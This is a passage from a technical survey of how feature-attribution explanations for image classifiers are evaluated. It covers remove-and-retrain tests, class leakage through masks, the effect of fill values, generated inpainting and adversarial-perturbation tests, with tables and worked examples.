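| Sobel filter | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Gradients | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

In the removal test, all three basic methods did worse than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true at every level of removal, but in their full results Guided Backprop was slightly ahead of random on all three collections when only 10% of pixels were removed. Adding SmoothGrad often made the results worse. On Food 101, with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy was 68.4% for the random ranking, 78.4% for gradients and 83.1% for gradients with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on every collection.

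Keep-and-retrain gave almost the opposite result. The three basic methods beat a random baseline, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did not. On the other two datasets, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did beat the baseline but scored worse than gradients and Integrated Gradients. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because most methods scored within a narrow range, so it distinguished them poorly.

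The two columns together show that, oddly, both ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking were more useful to a new network than a random sample of pixels. Removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-ranked tenth, and a network trained on that tenth reached 68.2% accuracy. The highest-ranked tenth gave 70.4%, and a random tenth only about 63.5%. If the map were merely bad, its lowest-ranked pixels should be no more useful than random ones.

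### A different network and redundant evidence

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one that the attribution maps explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that if accuracy falls further than under a random ranking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels did not matter or other pixels contain the same information.

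The second possibility can make a correct explanation look useless. Suppose the pneumonia classifier described earlier relied only on the hospital's metal token, and an attribution map correctly highlighted the token. ROAR would erase the token from every X-ray, and the new network would learn to diagnose pneumonia from the lungs. Its accuracy might hardly change, in which case the map would get a poor score.

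Hooker and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant copy is removed. That helps only if the ranking puts all the copies near the top, but a faithful map of the token classifier need not rank the lungs second.

In an appendix, they accept that a random ranking can beat the best possible one for models that ignore some features. For such models they recommend recomputing the attribution maps after each round of retraining, but they consider this unnecessary for deep networks. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adopted this procedure for text classifiers under the name Recursive ROAR. According to a follow-up, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), redundancy in the data otherwise interferes with the score. In the X-ray example, the second round of maps would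 highlight the lungs, and removing the lungs would finally lower accuracy. But those maps would explain the second network, so they would not show whether the first map was right about the token.

The score also describes a whole dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to a particular prediction. A doctor couldn't use it to find out why a classifier flagged one patient's scan. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) add that ROAR trains a different network for each attribution method, which makes comparisons between methods less fair.

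### Evidence with a negative score

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why the lowest-ranked pixels are so informative. Gradients and Integrated Gradients give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image until the end, even though they greatly affect the network's prediction.

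These pixels can even become more informative after removal. A handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 share a long stroke. In a picture of a 1, the stroke supports the label and gets a positive score, so ROAR erases it. In a picture of a 7, the same stroke can count as evidence for a 1 and get a negative score, so it stays. The stroke then appears only in the 7s, and a new network can use it to recognise them. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features that classes share, assuming that removal completely erases the feature from the classes it supports most.

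Cai and colleagues also repeated the comparison on three small datasets. When they removed 90% of the pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, new networks reached 63.3% accuracy under the random ranking and 79.5% under Integrated Gradients, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' result. When they kept only the top-ranked tenth of pixels instead, accuracy under Integrated Gradients was 83.9%. Integrated Gradients came first among the three methods they compared on all three datasets. They conclude that keep-and-retrain is the better test.

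Part of their argument is circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to perform best because it has a stronger theoretical basis, and they treat the fact that it did as a sign that the test works. They defend keep-and-retrain against Hooker and colleagues' criticism by pointing out that the original comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. Squaring makes negative scores positive, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad avoid the problem with negative pixels that affects the basic methods.

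If signs were the whole problem, ranking pixels by the size of their scores should solve it. Hooker and colleagues had tried this by squaring the scores of the three basic methods, which then did slightly better than random but nowhere near as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. Cai and colleagues tried it with a cheaper test that retrains only the network's last layer. The lower the accuracy after removal, the better the map:

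| Dataset | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 32.9% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 15.3% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 13.2% |

All three methods clearly beat random on digits, but the differences were small on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 the methods did worse than random. Negative scores therefore explain only part of ROAR's result.

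### Holes that reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another reason, which they call class information leakage. A network retrained on thousands of images with holes in them can learn which hole shapes and positions go with which class.

They describe it with mutual information, written *I*, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that marks the removed pixels, and *x*′ the image after filling. A vertical bar means "given". Then

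*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

or, in words,

outcome = feature information + mask information − mitigator

The outcome is everything the filled image reveals about the class, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. Feature information is what the pixel values reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. Mask information is what the mask reveals by itself. The mitigator is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the holes are obvious, the filled image already reveals the mask, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information counts towards the outcome.

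Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Assume that both answers are equally common and that the background is plain. A perfect attribution map highlights the object, and ROAR replaces every pixel of it. The picture now contains only background and a grey hole. But the hole is on the left whenever the object was, so a retrained network can still be right every time. With a fill that blends invisibly into the background, it could only guess. In bits, the terms are:

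| Term | Visible grey hole | Invisible fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

With the grey fill, ROAR would therefore find no drop in accuracy and give a perfect map the worst possible score.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which they computed for CIFAR-10 with eight attribution methods based on Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. With the most revealing masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for complete photographs. A small network could also identify, with almost no errors, which pixels had been replaced by the average colour, so the mitigator was close to zero.

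This can happen because the network that produced the maps processed the whole photograph. Its maps can contain traces of its prediction or a rough outline of the object, and the masks pass these on to the new network.

A random mask has no such link with the class, so leakage doesn't raise accuracy for the random ranking. In ROAR, leakage keeps accuracy high for real attribution maps, which makes them look worse than random. In keep-and-retrain, high accuracy is the goal, so leakage makes them look better. Rong and colleagues describe a useless map that would get a perfect score in keep-and-retrain because it always hides the top of the image for one class and the bottom for the other. Leakage could therefore help to explain both columns of Hooker and colleagues' results for the basic methods, as well as the success of Integrated Gradients in Cai and colleagues' version.

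### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues' remedy is a fill that is harder to detect, called noisy linear imputation. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

1. Write an equation for each missing pixel that sets it equal to a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
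2. Insert the values of the neighbours that are still visible.
3. Solve all the equations together, because missing pixels are often next to each other.
4. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

Suppose two missing pixels, *p* and *q*, are side by side. If the visible neighbours contribute 0.55 to *p* and 0.20 to *q*, the equations are *p* = 0.55 + *q*/6 and *q* = 0.20 + *p*/6, which give *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3. The filled-in area looks like a smooth patch of the surrounding colours, with some grain.

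Rong and colleagues then checked whether different versions of the test ranked the eight attribution methods in the same order. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of versions, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. "Mean" is the average-colour fill and "linear" is the new fill.

| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, linear | Food 101, mean | Food 101, linear |
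| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing top pixels or keeping them, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Removing top pixels or keeping them, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With or without retraining, removing top pixels | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With or without retraining, keeping top pixels | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, the new fill made previously unrelated rankings fairly similar. With this fill, retraining barely affected the order of the methods, so Rong and colleagues propose skipping it. They call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

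The results on Food 101 are weaker than the paper's main text suggests. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement between removing and keeping the top pixels fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that many curves were so close that small differences could change the order. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding relevant ones.

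ROAD also does not remove the effect of unfamiliar images on accuracy. When 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs were removed in the order given by one of the methods (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) and replaced using the linear fill, the original network was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a retrained one. The methods may rank the same with and without retraining, but the size of the drop in accuracy still does not measure how much evidence was lost.

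### Blurred maps get better scores

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticise both tests using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring an attribution map without using the network or the image therefore can't add information about the network. They argue that a test of how well maps reflect the network should not systematically prefer blurred ones.

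ROAR can give a better score to maps that carry less information about the model, as an example with two pixels shows. Each pixel is 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. An explanation method highlights the first pixel half the time and the second pixel otherwise, depending on some property of the model. ROAR sets the highlighted pixel to 0. A retrained classifier can still be right 75% of the time, because the first pixel survives half the time. If every map is then processed so that the first pixel always ranks highest, ROAR always removes that pixel, and accuracy drops to 50%. ROAR counts the larger drop as an improvement, although the processed maps no longer depend on the model.

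Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps on three image collections with two simple filters, one that takes a weighted average of nearby scores and one that takes their maximum. Across combinations of dataset, map and level of removal, averaging improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the maximum filter in 74. ROAD had the same weakness, with improvements in 78 comparisons for averaging and 76 for the maximum filter. Many of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect for its own method, whose ROAR result on CIFAR-10 caught up with those of two rivals after smoothing.

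The theorem shows that a better score doesn't prove that a map contains more information about the network, but a blurred map could still be as good an explanation or a better one. Blurring can average out noise, so the blurred map might rank the important regions more accurately even though it contains no new information. In the two-pixel example, the processed map always picks the pixel that determines the label, which would be the right answer for any model that had learned the task.

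A simpler experiment in the same paper is more damaging. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which uses any information about the network. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle. The accuracies after retraining were:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
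| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can reconstruct much of an image from scattered remaining pixels, while a large hole may remove the whole object, such as a bird. A randomly placed rectangle would therefore count as an excellent explanation under ROAR. A simple measure of how fragmented the masks were also accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across ordinary attribution methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. Song and colleagues recommend reporting this measure alongside ROAR scores.

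### Which of ROAR's conclusions survive

The contrast between 0.5% and 63.53% accuracy reported in 2018 is still strong evidence that a network can fail on a masked image that contains most of the information needed to classify it. Random masks don't depend on the class, so they can't have leaked it to the retrained networks.

The finding that basic attribution methods are no better than chance should be read more narrowly. Cai and colleagues reproduced the measurements, but scattered holes, negative scores and leakage can all make a reasonable map look worse than random. The measurements do show that removing the top-ranked pixels leaves plenty of information for a new network to learn from. This result is about the altered images and only indirectly about the original network's reasoning.

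Comparing the two ends of the same ranking is somewhat fairer than comparing top-ranked pixels with random ones, because negative scores and leakage can affect both ends. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, subtract the accuracy of networks trained on the lowest-ranked pixels from that of networks trained on the same number of highest-ranked pixels. In Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results with a tenth of the pixels visible, this difference is 0.9 points for gradients, 2.2 for Integrated Gradients and 52.2 for SmoothGrad-Squared. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, so negative scores could not distort their ranking. They still found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks can fail badly, which supports the doubts about plain gradients raised by the original test, although the gradients of adversarially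 trained networks did reasonably well.

The evidence on Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad is mixed. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned the network on images with randomly chosen patches missing, then removed one square patch at a time to avoid leakage. On ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients did best among the methods that work with any type of network, and SmoothGrad made maps less accurate, as Hooker and colleagues had found. But when Rong and colleagues used their linear fill, adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients improved its results on CIFAR-10. Cai and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from random on a transformer trained on ImageNet, even with their preferred tests.

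Hooker and colleagues also suggested that the size of a score may matter far more than its sign. Hesse and colleagues, however, found that the better methods' scores were more accurate with their signs than without. They suspect that whether the sign helps depends on how much of the image is missing. Attribution methods compute scores for the intact image, so the signs may be reliable when one patch is removed but not when most of the image is.

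The least secure of the original conclusions is that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad work very well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues' rectangles show that compact holes lower accuracy sharply even when their position is random. Hooker and colleagues' random ranking removed only scattered pixels, so it was not a fair control for compact holes. The advantage also disappeared in Rong and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, where both methods did worse than plain Integrated Gradients with either the average-colour or the linear fill.

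Researchers still use both tests. Sarpong and Commey count ROAR and keep-and-retrain among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because they control for unfamiliar inputs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD to compare a new method with other methods on ImageNet. When the top-ranked pixels were removed, the new method came first on one of three networks and was within about 0.001 to 0.003 of another method on the other two. Repeated runs varied by up to 0.003, so these gaps are too small to rank the two methods.

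## How the fill value changes which explanation wins

Unfamiliar images are not the only reason why a removal test depends on the fill. Take a model that computes *f* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ and give it the input (4, 1). Nothing about this model is hidden, and it applies the same formula to every input, however strange. Replacing feature *i*, which has weight *w*ᵢ, with a fill value *b* lowers the output by

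*w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*)

With a fill of 0, replacing feature 1 lowers the output by 4 and replacing feature 2 lowers it by 3, so feature 1 seems more important. With a fill of −1, the drops are 5 and 6, so feature 2 seems more important. Both fills could occur because engineers often rescale pixel values so that 0 is the average colour and negative numbers are darker.

The fill value also changes which explanation wins a deletion test. Plain gradients score the features 1 and 3, so they rank feature 2 first. Gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, scores them 4 and 3, so it ranks feature 1 first. With a fill of 0, removing feature 1 first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, a total of 3, while removing feature 2 first gives 4 and then 0, a total of 4. Gradient × input wins because the lower total is better. With a fill of −1, the totals are −2 for gradient × input and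 −3 for plain gradients, so plain gradients win. Both results are valid because a feature's importance is defined only relative to a chosen comparison value.

### An early warning from a small network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues found the same dependence on the fill value in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four explanation methods, with an edge detector as a control, by replacing up to 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

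When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient × input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. The test was then repeated with the lowest-ranked pixels replaced first, so that a slow fall in confidence counted as good. This time the order of the methods was the same with both fills, but it was the reverse of the earlier one, with the edge detector among the best and gradient × input last.

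Tomsett and colleagues suggest that the edge detector succeeds because it gives its lowest scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting these with the average colour removes little that identifies the object. A method can therefore score well on this test by locating the plain areas of a picture.

They also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order on different pictures, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

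α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and most were much lower. This does not prove that the tests were faulty, because one method could really be better than another on some pictures and worse on others.

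Tomsett and colleagues found that two scores meant to measure an explanation's faithfulness agreed only weakly. One score measured how well a map's pixel scores correlated with the effect of replacing single pixels. The other measured the effect of replacing the top-ranked pixels in sequence. Across pictures, the correlation between the two was only 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. The study covered one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general result.

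### Eleven fills on ResNet-50

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, running the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 explanation methods, over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 fills. The fills included single colours (such as black or the average colour), random noise, shuffled versions of the removed pixels, and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that favours a particular method. The same thing happened with a vision transformer.

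Picard and colleagues analysed linear models with any number of features to show that deep networks are not the cause. Their first proposition is that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and simple occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score when the fill is 0. The proposition is correct, although the printed proof drops a minus sign. In a linear model, all four methods rank features by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, which is how much the output falls when feature *i* becomes 0.

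The paper's second proposition is that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature. As the paper defines the test, the reverse is true. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature raises the output by half the feature's weight on average. In the example above, the gradient order gives average outputs of 8.5 and 9, totalling 17.5, while the opposite order gives 7.5 and 9, totalling 16.5. Lower is better, so the gradient order is the worst. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same average total.

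The general claim still holds despite this error, because a constant fill is enough to change which explanation wins. The best order for a fill *b* always ranks inputs by *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*). The further *b* lies below the input values, the closer this comes to ranking by weight alone, as plain gradients do.

The formula also shows why a method does well when it uses the same fill as the test. On a linear model, Integrated Gradients with *b* as its reference value computes *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *b*) exactly, so it gets the best possible score for any *b*. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found a similar advantage on ResNet-50 in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When the test filled holes from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, while those computed with the average colour scored 0.40. Even the mismatched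 version beat every other kind of explanation they tried, so matching the fill did not determine the whole ranking.

### Why insertion rankings look stable

Insertion rankings changed much less from fill to fill in Picard and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments. They argue that this stability has a bad cause, and so is not a reason to prefer insertion.

Each altered image's score measures how unfamiliar the image is to the network. The score is the distance from the network's internal features for that image to the nearest known image's features. Suppose the network represents each image with two numbers, and the known images lie at (2, 1) and (5, 5). An altered image at (8, 9) is 5 units from the nearer one, so its score is 5.

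Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, and the images stay out of distribution for much of the test. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score comes from these out-of-distribution images. In deletion, most of the score comes from a few early steps, when the photograph is still nearly intact. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever explanation brings the image back into distribution in the fewest steps, and this could be much the same explanation for every fill.

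This account is plausible, but the 80% figure is not direct evidence for it, because a step at which every explanation produces the same confidence adds to the score without affecting the ranking. Testing the account would require measuring how much of the difference between methods arises on unfamiliar images. Insertion was slightly less stable on the vision transformer, so the stability may depend on the network.

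The distance measure can also misestimate how familiar an input is, because it uses the network's own features, which missingness bias can distort. If a network represents a photograph with black squares much as it represents real crossword puzzles, the photograph will count as familiar.

### The trade-off between removing information and staying familiar

Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the image familiar to the network. They measured removal by how far the network's logits fell as the fill spread across the image. None of the existing fills did both well, because those that lowered the logits most also made the images most unfamiliar. Many fills weren't neutral either. When the whole image consisted of fill, ResNet-50 confidently predicted a class for most of the fills they tried.

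Part of this trade-off may come from how it was measured. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images can weaken the signal inside a network, which would lower the logits even if the image had lost no useful information. The same effect would then count as both successful removal and unfamiliarity.

To address this, Picard and colleagues make a separate fill for each network. They start from an image and adjust it until the features entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible, so that the layer's output depends almost entirely on its own constants. To keep the image from turning into meaningless specks, they describe it as a sum of wave patterns, fix the strength of each pattern at its average in the dataset, and adjust only the positions of the waves. The fills look very different for different networks, which supports the idea that no single colour is blank for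 all of them.

This fill achieved a better balance than the existing ones, but Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may not find the best image. They designed the fill to produce zero features when it covers the whole image, whereas a deletion test pastes pieces of it into a photograph. A piece next to a dog's ear, for example, has different surroundings and a visible border, and the method does not ensure that the network ignores it.

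### A test that black fill nearly erased

A study of breast scans shows how much the choice can matter. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a vision transformer that sorts MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They tried four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the patches with black, with white or with the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore a patch, much like the token dropping described earlier. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better:

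| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The last three methods adapt Grad-CAM or combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights. With black fill, Grad-CAM beats a random ranking by 0.008, which is within the margin of error, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats random by 0.176. A researcher who used only black fill might have concluded that none of these explanations was any good.

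The black scores are all close to one third, which suggests that the network stops distinguishing between scans almost as soon as any black appears, whichever patches it covers. The table averages the results for the three classes. If the network gave every masked scan the same three confidences, they would add up to 1 and their average would be one third.

Poolpol and colleagues set "black" to ten standard deviations below the average brightness, which is outside the range of the test scans. Filling patches with the darkest value that occurs in each scan separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did. The problem with black may therefore be its extreme value rather than the overwriting of patches.

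Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill. Their table supports this only weakly, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout lead in every column and the gaps between them are within the margin of error. The random score changes much more clearly with the fill. However, a wide gap between Grad-CAM and random doesn't prove that Grad-CAM is faithful, because compact holes may do more damage than scattered ones, as they did in Song and colleagues' retraining experiment.

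The study used only 116 test scans, and the transformer classified just 57% of them correctly. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should match what a model does whether or not the model is accurate. That is reasonable, but the effect could be larger or smaller in a more accurate model. The study also did not include convolutional networks.

### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues aimed to make the ranking of explanation methods independent of the fill. They tested ResNet-50 with 40 combinations of five fills, four region sizes and two training recipes. These combinations produced 17 different rankings when they removed the top-ranked regions first, and 23 when they removed the lowest-ranked first.

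They traced much of this disagreement to the random ranking. With a harsh fill, confidence collapses even when the regions are random, so a good explanation has little room to make it collapse faster. With a gentle fill, confidence stays high for random regions, so there is little room to preserve it better by removing unimportant regions first. Their remedy is to add the improvements over random in the two tests:

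(random − top first) + (lowest first − random) = lowest first − top first

The random score cancels when the two improvements over random are added. Suppose that under a harsh fill the areas under the curves are 0.10 for random, 0.04 for top first and 0.50 for lowest first. The improvements are 0.06 and 0.40, which add up to 0.46. Under a gentle fill, the areas might be 0.70, 0.35 and 0.81. The improvements are then 0.35 and 0.11, but the total is still 0.46.

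With this combined score, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 rankings, which differed mostly in how they ordered the methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the score's variance across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate improvements.

Subtracting one score from the other removes the random score but not every other effect of the fill. When Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 10 fills and 12 explanation methods, the ranking of methods still changed with the fill. They attribute this to the fills in the original study, which they say did not remove enough information. The number of methods may also have contributed, since ranking more methods gives neighbouring ones more chances to swap places.

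Researchers now often report the difference between insertion and deletion as a single faithfulness score, as in *Learn to Rank* (2026). When both tests use the same fill, this is the same as Blücher and colleagues' combined score, because restoring the top-ranked pixels first to an empty image produces the same images, in reverse order, as removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. But *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows Petsiuk and colleagues in using black for deletion and blur for insertion, so a random ranking's two scores no longer cancel. If a random ranking scores 0.6 with blur and 0.2 with black, its combined score is 0.4 even though it contains no information about the model. Readers therefore can't judge an explanation's score without seeing the random one.

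Møller and colleagues also train a network to produce maps that do well on these curves. If the test rewards a side effect of the fill, such training will reward it too.

### Filling holes with generated content

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) proposed filling the removed region with plausible content. They used an image generator that matches the fill to its surroundings. In principle, the classifier's confidence without the region is then its average confidence over all plausible fills.

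Their explanation method, FIDO, looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the prediction. It gives each pixel a probability of staying visible and repeats these steps:

1. Choose the visible pixels at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Have the generator paint the rest.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Adjust the probabilities to keep the class score high with fewer visible pixels.

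Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs and found that ResNet's confidence in the correct class was much higher when the pixels were replaced with generated content than with grey, blur or noise. They also ran FIDO with each fill and compared the resulting maps. One test crops the photograph to the highlighted area, enlarges the crop and gives a lower, better score for high confidence from a small area. FIDO scored −0.021 with the generator, 0.728 with noise, 0.766 with blur and 0.836 with grey. This is useful evidence because cropping needs no fill. Their deletion test is weaker evidence because it filled the holes with the same generator that the winning method had used. They acknowledge this advantage, but add that two other fills based on the surrounding pixels also beat grey, blur and noise in that test.

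Blücher and colleagues later tested a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, and found that it disrupted ResNet-50 less than any other fill. Patches from random training photographs did badly because they didn't fit the rest of the picture, even though each patch was natural. On a vision transformer, the diffusion model's fills had nearly the same effect as leaving out the patches they replaced. Since leaving patches out needs no artificial content, this agreement is a good argument for generated fills.

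The main remaining problem is that a generator can restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow and the test removes it, but the generator uses the rest of the image to fill the gap with more snow. Confidence stays high, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Picard and colleagues also show two quite different masks, one random and one structured, whose filled-in pictures had the same content and would get similar deletion scores.

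This may reflect a different definition of importance more than a defect. Chang and colleagues measure how much information a region gives the classifier beyond what the rest of the picture already implies. If the visible part of the scene implies snow, hiding some of the snow removes little information by this measure. But the measure would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier uses snow at all.

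A high score under random removal doesn't show whether a generated fill is suitable, because confidence stays high if the fill either does no damage or restores the removed evidence.

Generators can also make poor images, as Chang and colleagues acknowledged, and better generators have not fully solved this. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four generators for explaining a seal detector. Two often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and a third was inconsistent. The researchers chose the fourth, Stable Diffusion, by looking at the results. Blücher and colleagues give a reason to distrust such visual checks. One of their two ResNet-50s coped well with flat patches that looked obviously artificial, because it had learned during training to ignore them.

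Some generators also change pixels outside the hole. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that common diffusion tools compress and reconstruct the whole image, which leaves faint traces everywhere. Pasting the original pixels back outside the hole removes the traces there, but those inside the hole remain. Generated fills are therefore unsuitable for explaining a classifier that detects AI-generated images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) rejects them because they add the evidence such a classifier is meant to detect, and uses pixels from a matching source image instead.

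### Tiny adversarial changes in place of holes

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, change every colour value in the image by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale instead of making holes. Each value goes up or down, depending on which is expected to harm the classification more, based on the gradient. This adversarial attack can change the network's answer even though a person would notice no difference. The test then restores the original values in the order given by the attribution map, and a good map should bring the network's confidence back quickly.

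They compared this test with deletion and insertion on 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network. As controls, they included a random map, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. Consistency in the table is the average Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) between the rankings from different combinations.

| Test | Random map last | Edge detector second to last | Consistency |
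| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

Confidence also rose much more steadily in the new test, increasing or staying level in 97% of the steps. In the other tests, it moved in the expected direction in only about two thirds of the steps. SmoothGrad ranked first on average and plain gradients second.

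The results on the controls are good, but the test's design favours gradients. In the linear model from the start of this section, the attack shifts each feature by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the output. Undoing the shift restores ε for feature 1 and 3ε for feature 2, whatever the input values are, so ranking features by gradient size is always best. Networks behave roughly like linear models under very small changes, so SmoothGrad and plain gradients would be expected to do well even if they were poor guides to the content the network uses. With insertion from blur, plain gradients scored worse than all 13 other explanation methods in the study. The steady rise in confidence has a similar explanation, since every change in the attack is meant to lower confidence and undoing any of them should raise it.

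Nieradzik and colleagues argue that the altered images stay close to the originals, and show that the distribution of colour values barely changes. This is weak evidence that the images resemble what the network was trained on, because shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would not change the distribution at all. Kang and colleagues found that a network's internal representation of an adversarial image can be far from its representations of ordinary images.

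The test also never removes anything. A cat's ear may become one step brighter or darker, but it is still there. The score shows where the network is most sensitive to tiny harmful changes, and a network could be highly sensitive to changes in the background while still relying on the ear to recognise the cat.

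## Training on masked inputs before the test

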